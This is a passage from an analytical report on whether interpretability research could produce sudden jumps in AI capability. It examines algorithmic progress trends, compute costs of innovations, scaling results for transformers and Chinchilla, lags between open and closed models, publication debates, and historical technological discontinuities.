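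"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used pictures of what a network had learned to show that the first layer of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, was missing some kinds of pattern and distorting others. Making that layer's filters smaller and moving them across the image in shorter steps lowered a single network's error rate on ImageNet by about 1.7 percentage points, roughly a year after AlexNet. The finding led directly to a better design and, for a time, to the best published result. However, the improvement came from changing two settings that any developer might have tried, and later networks soon overtook it.

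Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis that mixes intuition with experiments, and argues that all major innovations come from extensive study of how networks learn and behave. His example is positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. Early encodings worked poorly on long texts. Researchers studied why and designed better ones, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. He offers this as an answer to the bitter lesson, because the new encodings scaled well and built in no human knowledge of language.

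Someone on the forum asked which additions to neural networks, apart from attention, had survived scaling. The reply named better positional encodings, residual connections (which let information skip past layers), and layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range). Both sides therefore accept that some carefully reasoned changes have lasted, but they disagree about whether that reasoning was interpretability.

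If interpretability includes all careful study of how networks behave, then it has contributed to algorithmic progress all along, and its gains are already part of the usual 3× a year. A sudden jump would have to come from something different in kind, such as recovering networks' algorithms in detail. If the term covers only cases where researchers explain a mechanism and someone then uses that explanation to design a better network, the measured gains are worth a few weeks or months of progress each, and most have uncertain origins.

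Participants in the forum discussion also disagreed about whether a finding helps capability or safety work more. One argued that improving capability is easier than making AI safe and employs more people, so others will mostly use published findings for capability. Another pointed out that this may not follow, because if capability is easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more way adds little. The histories of gates, short filters and lookup tables fit the second argument fairly well, since developers had other ways to arrive at each of them.

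There are also few published cases to judge from. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people work full time on interpretability, and until recently most of them studied small networks. Companies have commercial reasons not to publish a finding that makes their best model cheaper to train, so the published cases may leave out the most valuable ones. Chan himself warned against taking too much comfort from the failures. Because so few advances survive scaling, each new case is little help in predicting the next, and a single one that did survive could have a very large effect.

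## How new algorithms spread and combine with larger training runs

Before a new idea reaches a leading model, researchers have to test it on small networks and, if it helps, on larger ones. They then combine it with other changes for the next big training run, which usually also has more chips and data. People who expect gradual progress think interpretability findings will go through the same stages. Outsiders would then see a somewhat better model arrive roughly on schedule, and could not tell how much any one finding had contributed.

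### What it costs to find a new method

The early stages need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and counted the operations in the experiments that each original paper reported.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments |
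|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces of words | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer (2017) | Replaces the LSTM's running summary with attention | 4 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the training of one model among many chips | Negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention faster with the same result | 6.2 × 10^20 |

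An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so one running at full speed could repeat every experiment in the transformer paper in about 11 hours. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a similar share needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no computation. Many of those nine speed up a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them with a few short runs on many chips.

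Barnett found that the number of operations needed per algorithmic innovation grew about 2.5× a year, excluding the nine innovations that needed the fewest, while computation became only about 1.3× cheaper a year. If that growth continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 operations, still 10 to 100 times fewer than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

These figures understate what the researchers spent, because papers rarely report failed experiments. Tests at larger scale, often by other teams, can also cost far more than the original work. The catalogue leaves out any algorithms that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have developed but not published.

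Even so, anyone who reads about an interpretability finding in a small model, including a university group or a startup, can probably afford to turn it into an experiment. This makes it less likely that one company would have a promising idea to itself. Testing whether the gain survives in a much larger model is expensive, and far fewer organizations can pay for it.

### Why many small gains shrink

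In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much extra compute the older version needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and a handful by a factor of about 2. The researchers also found that people who propose a method usually report a significantly larger gain than later papers that compare it with others.

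This is probably partly because researchers tune a new method more carefully than the old one. For years, Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting a transformer's weights, seemed far better than a simpler procedure called stochastic gradient descent. Later work found only a small gap once the simpler procedure had the right settings. Estimates can differ widely even for changes that have lasted. One group put the saving from rotary encodings, a kind of positional encoding, at 10–30%, and another put it at 70%.

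Gains also overlap. If one change saves 2× in compute and another saves 3×, the usual assumption is that together they save 6×. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied all the separate savings in their small-scale tests, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, they got 21.7×, but the actual difference between the old recipe and the new one was 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts no longer fit together. Testing a new part by swapping the old one back into the new recipe makes the new part look more valuable than it was.

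7.9× is about two-thirds of 21.7× on a logarithmic scale. If the same reduction applied to an interpretability finding that improved efficiency 1.3× on its own, adding it to a finished training recipe would multiply efficiency by about 1.2×, equivalent to two months of progress at 3× a year. Three such findings in one year would multiply efficiency by 1.7×. In a year when algorithms improved 3× and physical compute grew 5×, they would account for about half of the algorithmic progress but only a fifth of the growth in effective compute. Someone who saw only the finished model could not identify their contribution.

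Some gains fade because the network gets bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study of data filtering, in which developers remove poor text before training. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but the benefit fell as compute grew, until it was better not to filter.

### Why other gains grow

The transformer had the opposite pattern. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each. With C for training compute, the prediction error was:

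transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

They take 1.9 as the error that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's error falls faster as C grows. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C:

advantage ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 × C^0.388

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The table gives the result at several scales. Its last column covers a change in how developers divide up compute, which the next part explains.

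| Training compute (operations) | Transformer's advantage over the LSTM | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6× | Not calculated |
| 10^18 | 90× | Not calculated |
| 10^20 | 540× | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (their figure for 2023) | 3,600× | 3.7× |
| 10^23 | 7,900× | 7× |

The published total for 2023 is 3,360×, slightly lower than in the table because the constants printed here are rounded. The transformer column describes a modern recipe that already uses the Chinchilla rule, so the two columns overlap. Gundlach and colleagues split the 3,360× into factors of about 350× for the transformer itself, 3.7× for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6× for all the smaller changes together.

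This counts against the view that progress comes from many modest gains, because one idea, the transformer, accounts for most of the progress and the many small improvements for very little. But only part of that gain came at once. Forethought puts the transformer's advantage at about 91× at the amount of compute developers used when Google introduced it, which is about four years of progress at 3× a year. The rest came later, as companies trained larger models, and without larger computers the advantage would have stayed near 90×.

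A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. Researchers who compare each year's models with the LSTM see efficiency rise every year and may conclude that people keep finding new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which they assume need half as much compute as ordinary transformers at every scale. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve when measured against ordinary transformers.

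The transformer result is uncertain. As Epoch AI's newsletter points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the estimate for the largest models extends the curve by more than five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. A less cautious way of making the same change gave a range of 17× to 2.2 million×. Few people have tried to tune very large LSTMs, and better tuning could narrow their gap with transformers.

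The experiments also left out improvements in training data. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× for roughly the same years is about 6.5 times as large as 3,360×, and better training text could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests better data more than an old algorithm becoming more useful at larger scale. Developers improve data by collecting, filtering and rewriting text source by source, so such progress would fit the gradual view better than the transformer does.

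Other large gains may also depend on scale. The gain from mixture-of-experts models could be one, since two studies that Forethought cites found compute savings of 7× and 20×, where Gundlach and colleagues assumed 2×. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the technique behind reasoning models, probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward success. No one has yet measured how that gain changes with compute.

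### Chinchilla, an insight that needed no new hardware

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on a little text or a smaller network on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for choosing between them that favoured large networks. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this rule was wasteful. Their own rule takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it. They fitted this equation, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data:

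error = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. Under the 2020 rule, a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations would go to about 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens. The error terms for size and data are then 0.09 and 0.43, so most of the avoidable error comes from having too little text. The best division of the same budget is about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, which changes the terms to 0.19 and 0.24. A developer who switched to this division could reach the old error with 3.7 times less compute, and one who kept the old rule would need several times more compute to match the new error.

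This case comes closest, of those in this report, to a gain that developers could get at once on existing hardware. They needed no new chip or architecture, and could use the result in planning a training run as soon as DeepMind published it. Less than a year later, Meta's first Llama models included one with 65 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens per weight, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on fewer than two. By the time Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments, 20 tokens per weight was an ordinary starting point.

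A gain of 3.7× equals about 14 months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. Even a free improvement that the whole field could adopt immediately was far smaller than a ten-year jump, and within a year or so it had become part of the trend. The saving also grew with the size of training runs, and the same equation gives about 7× at 10^23 operations.

Chinchilla also came from understanding neural networks, though not from interpretability. Hoffmann and colleagues trained many networks and fitted a curve to learn how error depends on size and data, without looking inside any of the networks. An interpretability finding that revealed a comparable mistake in current practice could spread just as fast, but the jump would be larger only if developers were making a much bigger mistake.

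### A good idea that fails its first test

Because gains can grow with scale, researchers may discard a valuable method after a small test. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as a transformer at 10^18 operations, but its efficiency relative to the transformer grows with scale as quickly as the transformer's did relative to the LSTM. A team that tested only at 10^18 would reject it. The design would match the transformer's efficiency at about 6 × 10^18 operations, and at 10^27, near the size of the largest current runs, it would be about 1,500 times more efficient. That gain equals six to seven years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year.

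No one knows whether any design shows its advantage only at large scale. If one does, interpretability might help in finding it, because a researcher who understood why a method would scale could justify an expensive test that small-scale results did not support. Understanding could then lead to a sudden jump in capability.

Forethought gives a reason to doubt that a method whose advantage grows with scale would stay undiscovered for long. As training runs grow, even a clumsy version of the method would clearly beat the old one. If nobody had invented the transformer, a badly built one in 2026 might still be 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and many teams would notice. But a late discovery would also bring a larger gain. A method that would save 3× in compute today might save 100× if researchers first found it several years from now, on much larger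 computers. Growth in compute therefore makes jumps less likely only if the effect of earlier discovery outweighs the larger gains from late discoveries, and nobody has measured either effect.

### How quickly other developers catch up

A gain that spreads quickly gives no developer a long lead. The easiest lag to measure is between closed models, which companies offer only as a service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

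Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture.

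If effective compute at the frontier grows 10× a year, it grows about 2.2× in four months and 3.8× in seven. At that rate, a company that suddenly had a private 1,000× gain would be three years ahead, nine times the usual four-month lead.

These lags are an imperfect guide to how fast algorithms spread. They start when a company releases a model, though the company may have used the model's methods internally for months. They also depend on how much compute each developer has. And a developer can catch up by distilling a stronger model, without learning the leader's methods. Epoch AI's newsletter describes an early case in which distillation preserved 97% of a language model's abilities with about 3% of the original training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation also explains most of the fall in the cost of running models, which people often count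 as algorithmic progress.

The spread of reasoning models is the clearest example with known dates. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and published little about how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper describing its training. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not completely catch up. On the same benchmark, developers of open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

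Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that moving from ordinary models to reasoning models was equivalent to about 10× more pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run. At 3× a year, that is about two years of algorithmic progress. DeepSeek largely reproduced the advance in four months, without a published recipe. Releasing a product shows that an approach works, even when the company explains nothing. Knowing that the approach worked was probably a large part of what helped DeepSeek, because it could keep experimenting with some confidence of success.

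DeepSeek's case is less reassuring about a designed AI, because DeepSeek already had a strong language model to train further and researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades. If one company rewrote a network from a detailed understanding of its algorithms, rivals might need to repeat years of interpretability work before they could do the same, unless someone leaked or stole the result. They would learn from the product that such a rewrite was possible, but perhaps not where to begin.

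### When to publish

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether people who study neural networks should publish findings that could also make AI more capable. Soares wanted them to share such findings only within a trusted group. Two researchers who set out the arguments on both sides concluded that the decision depends on how much a particular result helps safety compared with how much it helps capability.

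They argued that publishing brings in more researchers, lets others check the work, and allows safety teams at different organizations to build on each other's results. They agreed that existing interpretability research had caused very few gains in capability that would not have happened anyway. This did not reassure them much, because better tools would probably help both safety and capability. The small number of gains might mean only that interpretability was still too weak to matter for either.

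They recommended deciding in stages. Researchers could immediately publish work with little potential to improve capability. Riskier work would first go to a few trusted people, who could help judge it. They also warned that a few decisions would account for most of the harm or benefit, so a researcher who had published five minor results without trouble should not conclude that publishing a major one would be safe.

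The collected opinions ranged widely. One contributor thought that nearly all of this research should be public, and that people worried about AI had much bigger problems. Another said that anyone who considers a project too dangerous to publish should usually work on something else, and noted that methods which make networks easier to understand tend to make them less capable. A third thought that real safety would require understanding language models well enough to write an ordinary program by hand that is about as good as GPT-2. This would be almost the same as designing an AI from an understanding of neural networks, and he expected it to bring a high risk of a massive increase in capability.

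Nanda was mostly against secrecy. He wanted a large field that valued understanding over improving a model's scores, and he thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice to publish. He thought researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone build a more capable model, as the work on induction heads had done. Indirect effects, such as someone later building on a basic insight, were in his view too hard to trace to guide decisions, and he thought trying to trace them would paralyse people. He would have been surprised if his own work on modular addition had been directly useful for capability.

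If most of the influence is indirect, as he suggests, interpretability would speed up progress in many small ways that nobody could separate from ordinary engineering. That would make a sudden jump less likely. The contribution would also be almost impossible to measure, so a lack of obvious cases would not prove it was small.

A more general argument for publishing is that far more people work on making AI capable than on interpretability, so a published finding could speed up interpretability by a much larger proportion. This holds only if the finding helps both fields about equally. A critic answered that there may be only one path of understanding, on which people learn to build powerful AI before they learn to make it safe. If so, sharing results would bring everyone to the dangerous part sooner.

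### How secrecy could turn a trend into a jump

Publication also affects whether progress looks smooth. Suppose one company finds three ways a year to make training 1.3× more efficient and publishes none of them. After four years, its twelve findings together multiply its efficiency by about 8×, after the discount for overlapping gains. That equals nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. If the company waits and uses them all in one training run, its next model will look to outsiders like a sudden jump, even though progress inside the company was gradual. If it had published each finding, every developer would have improved a little every few months.

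Rediscovery would shrink the lead. The gates, lookup tables and short filters that interpretability helped to explain could all have been discovered in other ways. If rivals independently found half of the twelve, the company would be only about 2.9× ahead, or about a year. The lead would be larger if secrecy also hid why the methods worked, since a rival who found one by trial and error would not know what to try next.

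Soares's proposed network would create a different kind of stock, because members would promise not to use their findings to advance capability. The findings would accumulate while ordinary hardware kept improving, creating an algorithmic overhang by design. This is safe as long as everyone keeps the promise and nobody steals the files. Otherwise, a single developer could apply years of findings at once, and more successful research would lead to a larger jump in capability.

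Open publication removes that risk but gives the findings to every developer, including careless ones. A scale-dependent method also helps developers with more compute more. By the curves above, a published transformer would give a university training at 10^18 operations a compute gain of about 90×, and a company training at 10^22 a gain of more than 3,000×. A small developer could still reach a dangerous ability with less compute than before, even as the largest companies moved further ahead.

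Hiding an algorithm may also be harder while training runs are growing. Forethought argues that if most important gains depend on scale, governments that limit the size of training runs have less need to restrict research, because many new algorithms would help little at the permitted size. But a policy that lets compute grow while trying to restrict algorithms would probably fail, since larger runs make the missing algorithms easier to find. Barnett is more doubtful that limits on compute would slow research much, because many past innovations needed very little of it. Both could be right if small computers are enough to invent a method but not to get most of its benefit.

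A convincing case for a jump would require a finding that gives a very large gain at the scale companies already use, because a gain that appears only in larger runs can arrive no faster than the chips do. It would also require evidence that rivals needed much longer than the usual four to seven months to match the finding. The case for a smooth trend would require evidence that understanding-based methods spread as easily as those researchers found by experiment, and that companies are not holding back a large stock of compatible improvements. Both cases depend on what laboratories have found but not published, which outsiders cannot check without access to internal records.

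## How often new understanding has caused jumps in other technologies

Outsiders cannot see what AI laboratories keep private, but the history of other technologies gives them a rough idea of how often progress jumps and how often a new scientific idea causes the jump.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from Facebook, Quora, a public bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. For the technologies it investigated, it chose measures that people might naturally care about, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and looked up past records. It then extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record came.

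Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear trend. Five others were ten to a hundred years ahead: the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa (2009). Another 48 events beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular for this to be surprising. Grace's summary and the project's statistics use a count of 38 trends, but her introduction gives 37.

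Of the 38 trends, 15 contained a jump of more than a century's progress, and 12 (32% of all the trends) had at least one such jump that also clearly departed from the earlier trend. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or about 1% in a decade. However, that average includes long stretches of ancient history, and most of the jumps came after 1800, when data are better and progress was faster. AI Impacts also studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

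Even in this sample, large, clear jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend, and for 38% in the trends that had at least one such jump.

### What caused the ten largest jumps

The table sorts the ten events by the role new theory played in each. The sorting is based on Grace's descriptions, and she is unsure what caused several of the events.

| Event | What improved | Years of past progress | Main cause |
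|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | New design theory and a valuable site |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | An experimental discovery that theory seemed to exclude |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Planes reached the necessary range |
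| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Engineers extended a method already in use on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A fundraiser persisted after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
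| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Colossal building in stone |

New theory came before the jump in only two cases, nuclear weapons and the bridge. In most of the others, people already knew the basic method, and the jump came when someone paid for an unusually large project or when slow improvements reached a useful level.

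Grace noticed that nuclear weapons and the superconductor both came with a big change in basic science. She estimates that the 20th century produced about 70 scientific advances of similar importance, so about 3% of them would have led to a jump of this size. The true share could be higher, because AI Impacts did not check most of the others. It did check penicillin, which produced no jump in any of the syphilis measures it examined. Penicillin was much less unpleasant than the previous drug, but apparently not much more effective among treated patients.

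### Nuclear weapons

Engineers compare explosives by their relative effectiveness, which is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of weight of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. In 1945, the atomic bomb Fat Man reached about 4,500.

Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more. At the old pace of one doubling every 500 years, those eleven would have taken about 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more precise data and estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. Other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

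The jump was this large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, only in late 1938. Grace (2015) writes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that a few years before nuclear weapons were used, even physicists generally had not thought them possible. Once governments took the idea seriously, they considered the weapons worth a significant fraction of national income. AI Impacts infers in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* that the bomb would already have been worth building before fission was discovered.

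The atomic bomb is the closest historical parallel to an algorithmic overhang. Industrial countries could already afford to build one but lacked the knowledge. Turning that knowledge into a bomb still took more than six years, and about 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went to factories and nuclear material. A rewritten AI system might need no new factories, so in that respect AI could jump faster than explosives did.

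The size of the jump was also more predictable for the nuclear bomb than it is for AI. A critic of AI Impacts' approach pointed out that early 20th-century measurements of atomic masses could have shown people how much energy nuclear reactions can release. People could not have predicted this from the slow improvement of chemical explosives. Researchers have no comparable measurements for software, and their guesses about how much it can still improve range from 10× to a thousand trillion times.

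### The George Washington Bridge

A suspension bridge's deck hangs from cables and has to resist bending in wind and under traffic. In the 1920s most long bridges had deep steel frameworks, called stiffening trusses, along their sides. The length of a span was usually about 60 times the thickness of its deck.

Othmar Ammann designed the George Washington Bridge using deflection theory, which engineers had not yet confirmed. The theory held that a longer deck needs less stiffness in proportion to its length, because its own weight helps to keep it still. When the bridge opened, its deck was only 12 feet thick and had no stiffening trusses, so the span was about 350 times the deck's thickness. Ammann's more flexible design saved nearly $10 million, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge*.

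The George Washington Bridge has a main span of 3,501 feet. According to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*, Ammann's 1924 design was more than twice as long as any earlier suspension bridge. When the bridge opened in 1931, it was still nearly twice as long as its largest predecessor. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*, this was a jump of 132 years of progress at the previous rate, but the history of bridge spans is so uneven that the size of any jump depends on how one draws the trend.

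The theory made a long, light bridge affordable, but it may not have been the only reason the bridge was so long. Grace is unsure of the reason, and notes that the bridge became the world's busiest for motor vehicles. Ammann needed a place where a crossing was worth the price. Interpretability findings may likewise increase capability most where developers already want to spend heavily.

### A superconductor that theory seemed to exclude

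A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one discovered, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin, or about −269°C. Over the following decades physicists found materials that worked at slightly higher temperatures. In 1957 they developed BCS theory, which explained the effect. Physicists took the theory to mean that nothing could superconduct above about 30 kelvin.

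In 1986, Bednorz and Müller found superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Earlier superconductors had mostly been metal alloys. A year later, the related material YBa2Cu3O7 worked at over 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* calculates that the jump equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1988 the record had reached about 125 kelvin, but physicists still had no accepted theory of why these ceramics work.

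Bednorz and Müller had searched for superconductors among oxides since 1983 because they suspected that copper atoms could carry electrons that interact strongly with the surrounding crystal. The established theory did not help them, and it may have discouraged other people from looking. A partial understanding of neural networks could mislead researchers in the same way if they mistook a limit on the designs they had studied for a limit on all designs.

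The discovery also started a faster trend, with the record rising 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace found that the pace of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. She did this count quickly and recommends checking it. If it is right, a sudden gain from a designed AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

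### How smooth progress produces a jump

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, took John Alcock and Arthur Brown about 16 hours in a modified bomber. They averaged around four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner, although there was no breakthrough in the speed of planes that year.

The Wright brothers' first plane reached about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been at most about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Planes kept getting faster, but their speed did not count in the transatlantic record until they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. When they could, 16 years of gains in speed entered the record at once.

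The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern more strictly. A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. To cross the Atlantic it must travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the 1950s, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this.

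A similar threshold could exist for designed AI. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a network, and each version is faster and more accurate than the last, but nobody uses one until it is as accurate as the original. If the speed advantage doubles every year and accuracy takes eight years to match the original's, users will see a 256× speedup when the first acceptable version appears, even though the research progressed gradually. People could see the jump coming if researchers published the speed and accuracy of each version.

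The first version of a technology to pass a threshold can also be poor in other ways. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, and it failed after about a month.

### How the choice of measure can hide or create a jump

The telegraph was an enormous advance for sending a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts chose, but a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

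Nuclear weapons look just as different when one counts cost. AI Impacts estimates the price of explosive power in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT, or its equivalent:

| Explosive | Cost per ton |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more nuclear bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average nuclear bomb, 1946, with development costs | $111,000 |

Measured by explosive power per dollar, the first nuclear weapons were no improvement. The comparison is rough because the prices for older explosives cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb. It also leaves out the cost of delivery. Grace wrote in 2015 that one plane could carry a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same explosive power with small conventional bombs took many planes and crews, which probably cost much more than the bombs.

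The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve one expects. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially. British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and by that standard it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Critics object that someone with enough measures to choose from can nearly always find one that progressed smoothly, so finding one proves little. A narrow enough measure will also nearly always contain a jump. One defence is to decide in advance which measures matter. Grace guessed in 2015 that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. The later survey gives this guess some support. Of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, 11 had a jump of more than a century's progress, but none of the six measures closer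 to a product's main purpose did. Both groups are small, and the team did not choose the measures at random.

Companies already spend enormous sums to get more ability from the same compute, so AI efficiency seems closer to a main purpose than to a side feature. That counts modestly against a jump. The speed of the trend matters even more, as the table shows by converting four historical gains to a field where algorithms improve 3× a year:

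| Event | Gain | Years at the technology's own pace | Years at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington Bridge | About 1.9× | 132 | 0.6 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | About 3× | 140 | 1.0 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | About 4× | 351 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear weapons | About 2,250× | About 7,000 | 7.0 |

Even a gain in AI as large as the one from nuclear weapons would fall short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The historical record therefore suggests that AI will rarely, if ever, jump a century ahead by this measure. It is weaker evidence about the chance of a sudden 1,000× gain.

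### Hanson's case that innovations are mostly small

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a more general argument against sudden jumps in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large pieces, and says research on innovation finds instead that most of the value comes from many small improvements. His example is the record for the best locomotive since about 1800. The record has some steps, but the biggest ones account for only a small part of the total gain. He adds that big ideas need many small ones to make them work, which spreads their effect over time.

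Hanson applies this to intelligence, which he thinks consists of many tools, most of them fairly specialized. He thinks people are drawn to simple theories of intelligence because academics like to reduce things to an essence. Organisms and industries improve through many small changes. If he is right, researchers who recovered a network's algorithms would find a long list of separate tricks, and rewriting each one would bring a small gain.

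Hanson disagreed about this for years with Yudkowsky, who pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson accepted that the original AlphaGo was a large step, but thought it was consistent with the previous 70 years of computing. He compared such cases to earthquakes. A single big earthquake should not much change estimates of how often big ones happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

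Hanson also proposed using citations to test how lumpy a field's progress is. Researchers cite important papers more often, so a field with lumpier progress should have its citations concentrated in fewer papers. Fields can be compared by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 200 citations in a field that averages 10 then scores 20, the same as a paper with 1,000 in a field that averages 50. These scores have nearly the same distribution in most fields. Hanson expected recent machine learning papers to have that distribution too, and said that a clear difference would change his mind.

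The test has several weaknesses. Hanson raised the possibility that citations reflect a paper's rank within its field, not the size of its contribution. The year's best paper would then collect about as many citations, relative to the average, whether it improved on the second best by 2× or by 1,000×. He thought this unlikely, and suggested patents as another source of data. A reader of his proposal noted that universities produce most citations, while companies keep some of their most valuable research secret. Physics also led to nuclear weapons, so if its citation curve matches those of other fields, an ordinary curve does not rule out an occasional enormous jump.

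Other readers questioned whether the past is a guide. One thought that AI would become lumpy only once it could improve itself, so ordinary citations to date would show only that it had not reached that point. Another said that many small advances led to the first nuclear bomb, and that each added nothing to its explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. This second reply is consistent with Hanson's view that innovations are small, but it shows that small innovations can still produce a sudden result when they are useful only in combination. The same might happen with the last parts of a network that researchers rewrite.

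Hanson said he would reconsider if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. The transformer seems to be one, although much of its advantage appeared only as training runs grew, which fits his view that big ideas take effect gradually. His 2019 forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away now looks too long. But that forecast depended on how much work remained as well as on whether progress comes in large jumps, and fast progress can still come in small steps.

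### Whether intelligence rests on one simple algorithm

The opposing view to Hanson's picture of many tools is that intelligence comes from one simple algorithm. If so, researchers could find it in one step or a few, and each step would bring a huge gain.

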